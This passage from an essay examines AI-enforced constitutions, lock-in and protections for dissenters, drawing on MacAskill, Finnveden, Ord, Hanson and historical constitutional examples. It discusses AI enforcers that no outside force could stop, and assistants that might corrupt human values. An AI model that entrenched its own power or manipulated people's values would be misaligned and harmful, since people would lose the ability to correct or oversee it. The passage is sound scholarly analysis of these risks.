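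Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all the internal drift it wanted to remove. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and accepts stagnation, which they think could remain stable for millions of years. The first step depends on reliably giving an advanced AI system a chosen goal, which they point out nobody yet knows how to do.

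Such a system could enforce an agreement between parties rather than a tyrant's will. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their armies' AI to uphold a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems. Finnveden and his co-authors similarly suggest that groups with serious disagreements could design AI systems around a compromise and give them the power to enforce it.

Protections that an AI system enforces could be very attractive to a minority. A majority that promises not to persecute a sect can't guarantee that its grandchildren will feel the same way. If an AI system enforced the promise, group B in the earlier example would no longer have to persuade group A to take risks on its behalf.

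The original version of the system would also preserve its makers' mistakes. Madison owned slaves all his life. If Americans in 1860 could have asked his ghost whether Congress could free the slaves in the Southern states, he would presumably have said no. A system that enforced free speech perfectly and froze everything else would have let abolitionists argue indefinitely but never change the law.

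*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a better arrangement, in which an institution resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For dissenters, the permanent part might be limited to the few freedoms that also separate abolitionists from slaveholders, such as speaking and leaving, and everything else would stay open to change. But this still requires someone to lock something in, which is MacAskill's lock-in paradox. Even a short list of freedoms raises the earlier problem of who counts. A British list from 1750 could easily have left out enslaved people, and one written today might leave out animals or AI systems that turn out to matter morally.

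### Permanent clauses and expiry dates

Germany already has a permanent list of constitutional protections. Article 79 of its Basic Law, which took effect in 1949, forbids any amendment that affects the federal structure or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Even a unanimous parliament could not lawfully repeal them. Under Article 146, however, the Basic Law expires when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

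The Federal Constitutional Court decides what the permanent clauses mean. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that let the state tap telephones without ever telling the people concerned, and that replaced their right to go to court with review by bodies that parliament appoints. Three judges dissented. How well a permanent clause protects dissenters therefore depends on how judges interpret it.

Permanent clauses can also protect a wrong, as the Corwin Amendment would have done. The US Constitution originally contained a similar clause with a time limit. Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and no amendment before then could change that. In March 1807 Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the clause allowed. Because the clause expired, opponents of the trade only had to wait and win an ordinary vote.

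In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law therefore "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He took the number from mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in slightly less than 19 years. Madison replied that regular expiry would cause periods without a government and uncertainty about property, and that people who did not repeal a law could reasonably count as consenting to it.

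Jefferson's calculation would no longer work if people lived much longer. If medicine cut the death rate to one adult in a thousand each year, half of the adults alive today would still be alive in almost 700 years, so the generation that wrote a constitution could outvote its successors for centuries. Forethought suspects that moral progress may need new people who grow up without too much pressure to agree with their elders. That would be a reason to keep expiry periods short, however long people live.

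Forethought recommends that every major new law or institution carry a reauthorization clause, so that it ends unless people renew it. The period could be 20 years, or it could depend on how much computing has taken place, which makes sense if AI systems think much faster than people. At a hundred times human speed, they would do 2,000 years of thinking in 20 years.

It gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding countries began with interim agreements in 1964 and started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, which took effect in 1973. Because the initial terms were temporary, other governments were more willing to join a project that the United States dominated.

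Expiry is much riskier for a minority when the expiring law protects that minority. In 1965 the US Voting Rights Act made certain states with a record of racial discrimination obtain federal approval before changing their voting rules. This requirement was temporary, and Congress had to renew it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. Each renewal gave opponents another chance to end it. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that selected the states because it relied on decades-old data. Regular review could have kept the formula up to date, but Congress had renewed it in 2006 without changing it.

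A sensible compromise is to put expiry dates on powers but not on protections. A police force's permission to scan messages, like the EU's exemption for companies, would lapse unless the legislature renewed it, while the right to send messages would stand unless the legislature repealed it. If the legislature deadlocked, dissenters would keep the right and the police would lose the power. This is harder to arrange with an AI enforcer, because its power protects the dissenters.

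### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time, perhaps centuries or more, deciding what to do with the future. He calls this second stage the long reflection. It would seem to benefit dissenters, because nobody could make a moral view permanent while the discussion continued. But some group might try to settle distant stars or build an army of loyal machines in the meantime, so somebody would have to prevent it.

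Robin Hanson objected to the idea on his blog in 2021, for much the same reason he later objected to MacAskill's limits on populous countries. He thought that preventing large changes everywhere for so long would require something close to a world government, and he did not trust such a government to end the period or keep opinion varied. The objection applies directly to dissenters, because a minority has no experiments in living to point to if nobody may act on the views being debated.

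An AI enforcer with a very narrow task could answer part of Hanson's objection. It might prevent only irreversible acts, such as claiming another star system, and leave communities free to live by new moral views. But people would disagree about which acts are irreversible. Opponents of abortion would say that abortion is, and people who want to protect a dying language might say the same of letting it die.

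Wei Dai, a programmer who worked on early designs for digital money, warned in a 2018 essay on neglected problems in AI safety that AI systems could corrupt human values, either deliberately or while trying to help. Human moral judgment developed in familiar conditions, and an assistant that keeps offering new powers and arguments might push people into situations where that judgment is unreliable. A long reflection might then end in agreement on something terrible without anyone using force. A minority that avoided such assistants would be useful to everyone else, just as users who ignored the adviser helped the others in Qiu and colleagues' model.

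MacAskill's viatopia is a looser idea because it would not require suspending ordinary politics for centuries, so it has fewer of the problems Hanson raises. But it also gives less guidance about what an AI system should enforce, and someone would have to judge whether a society was still well placed to reach a good future.

### Who could end it

*AGI and Lock-in* describes AI-run institutions as pursuing their values until an outside force stops them or their values require them to stop. If one institution dominates the world, no outside force can stop it. People could then end the arrangement only if its founders had included a way to do so.

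The obvious way to change a protection is by vote, but the size of the majority required creates a dilemma. Suppose the constitution protects a minority of 4%. If two-thirds of voters can end the protection, the minority can't stop them. If ending it takes 97%, the minority can block the change, but so can any other 4%, including people who profit from an injustice that the constitution happens to protect. The founders could let an ordinary majority add a protection or extend one to new groups, but require a very large majority in two votes several years apart to remove one. That rule would have helped the abolitionists and hindered the Corwin Amendment.

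The enforcer might also influence the voters, because it would know more than they did and would probably answer many of their questions. The constitution could forbid the enforcer to campaign, and could let people consult AI advisers that the enforcer didn't control. Neither safeguard would help if, as Forethought fears, rulers had designed the voters to approve.

The enforcer's authority could also expire after a fixed time unless people renewed it. If nothing replaced it, dissenters would have no protection from whoever was strongest at the time. The system could instead hand its forces over to several separate enforcers, each accountable to different voters, so that a failure to agree on renewal would divide power.

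### Grading the enforcers

Under the power test, an AI model's refusals depend on the consent of whoever can retrain it. If several independent bodies must approve any retraining, the refusals depend on the existence of several rival powers. Law-following AI also depends on rival powers, because it requires courts that the ruler doesn't control. Anthropic's limits on military use lasted as long as they did partly because the company could go to court.

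An AI-enforced constitution could remain in force even if nobody could challenge the ruler, because the AI enforcing it would be the dominant power. Its founders would have to choose the right protections and solve the problem of giving an AI system a reliable goal before switching it on. Someone who had already won control would have little reason to build a system that protected his critics. Several powers of similar strength would have more reason, since none could be sure of winning and each might need the protections itself. They could also inspect one another's machines. They would have to agree on the constitution while they could still refuse each other's terms, and they would be wise to begin with an interim version, as Intelsat's founders did.
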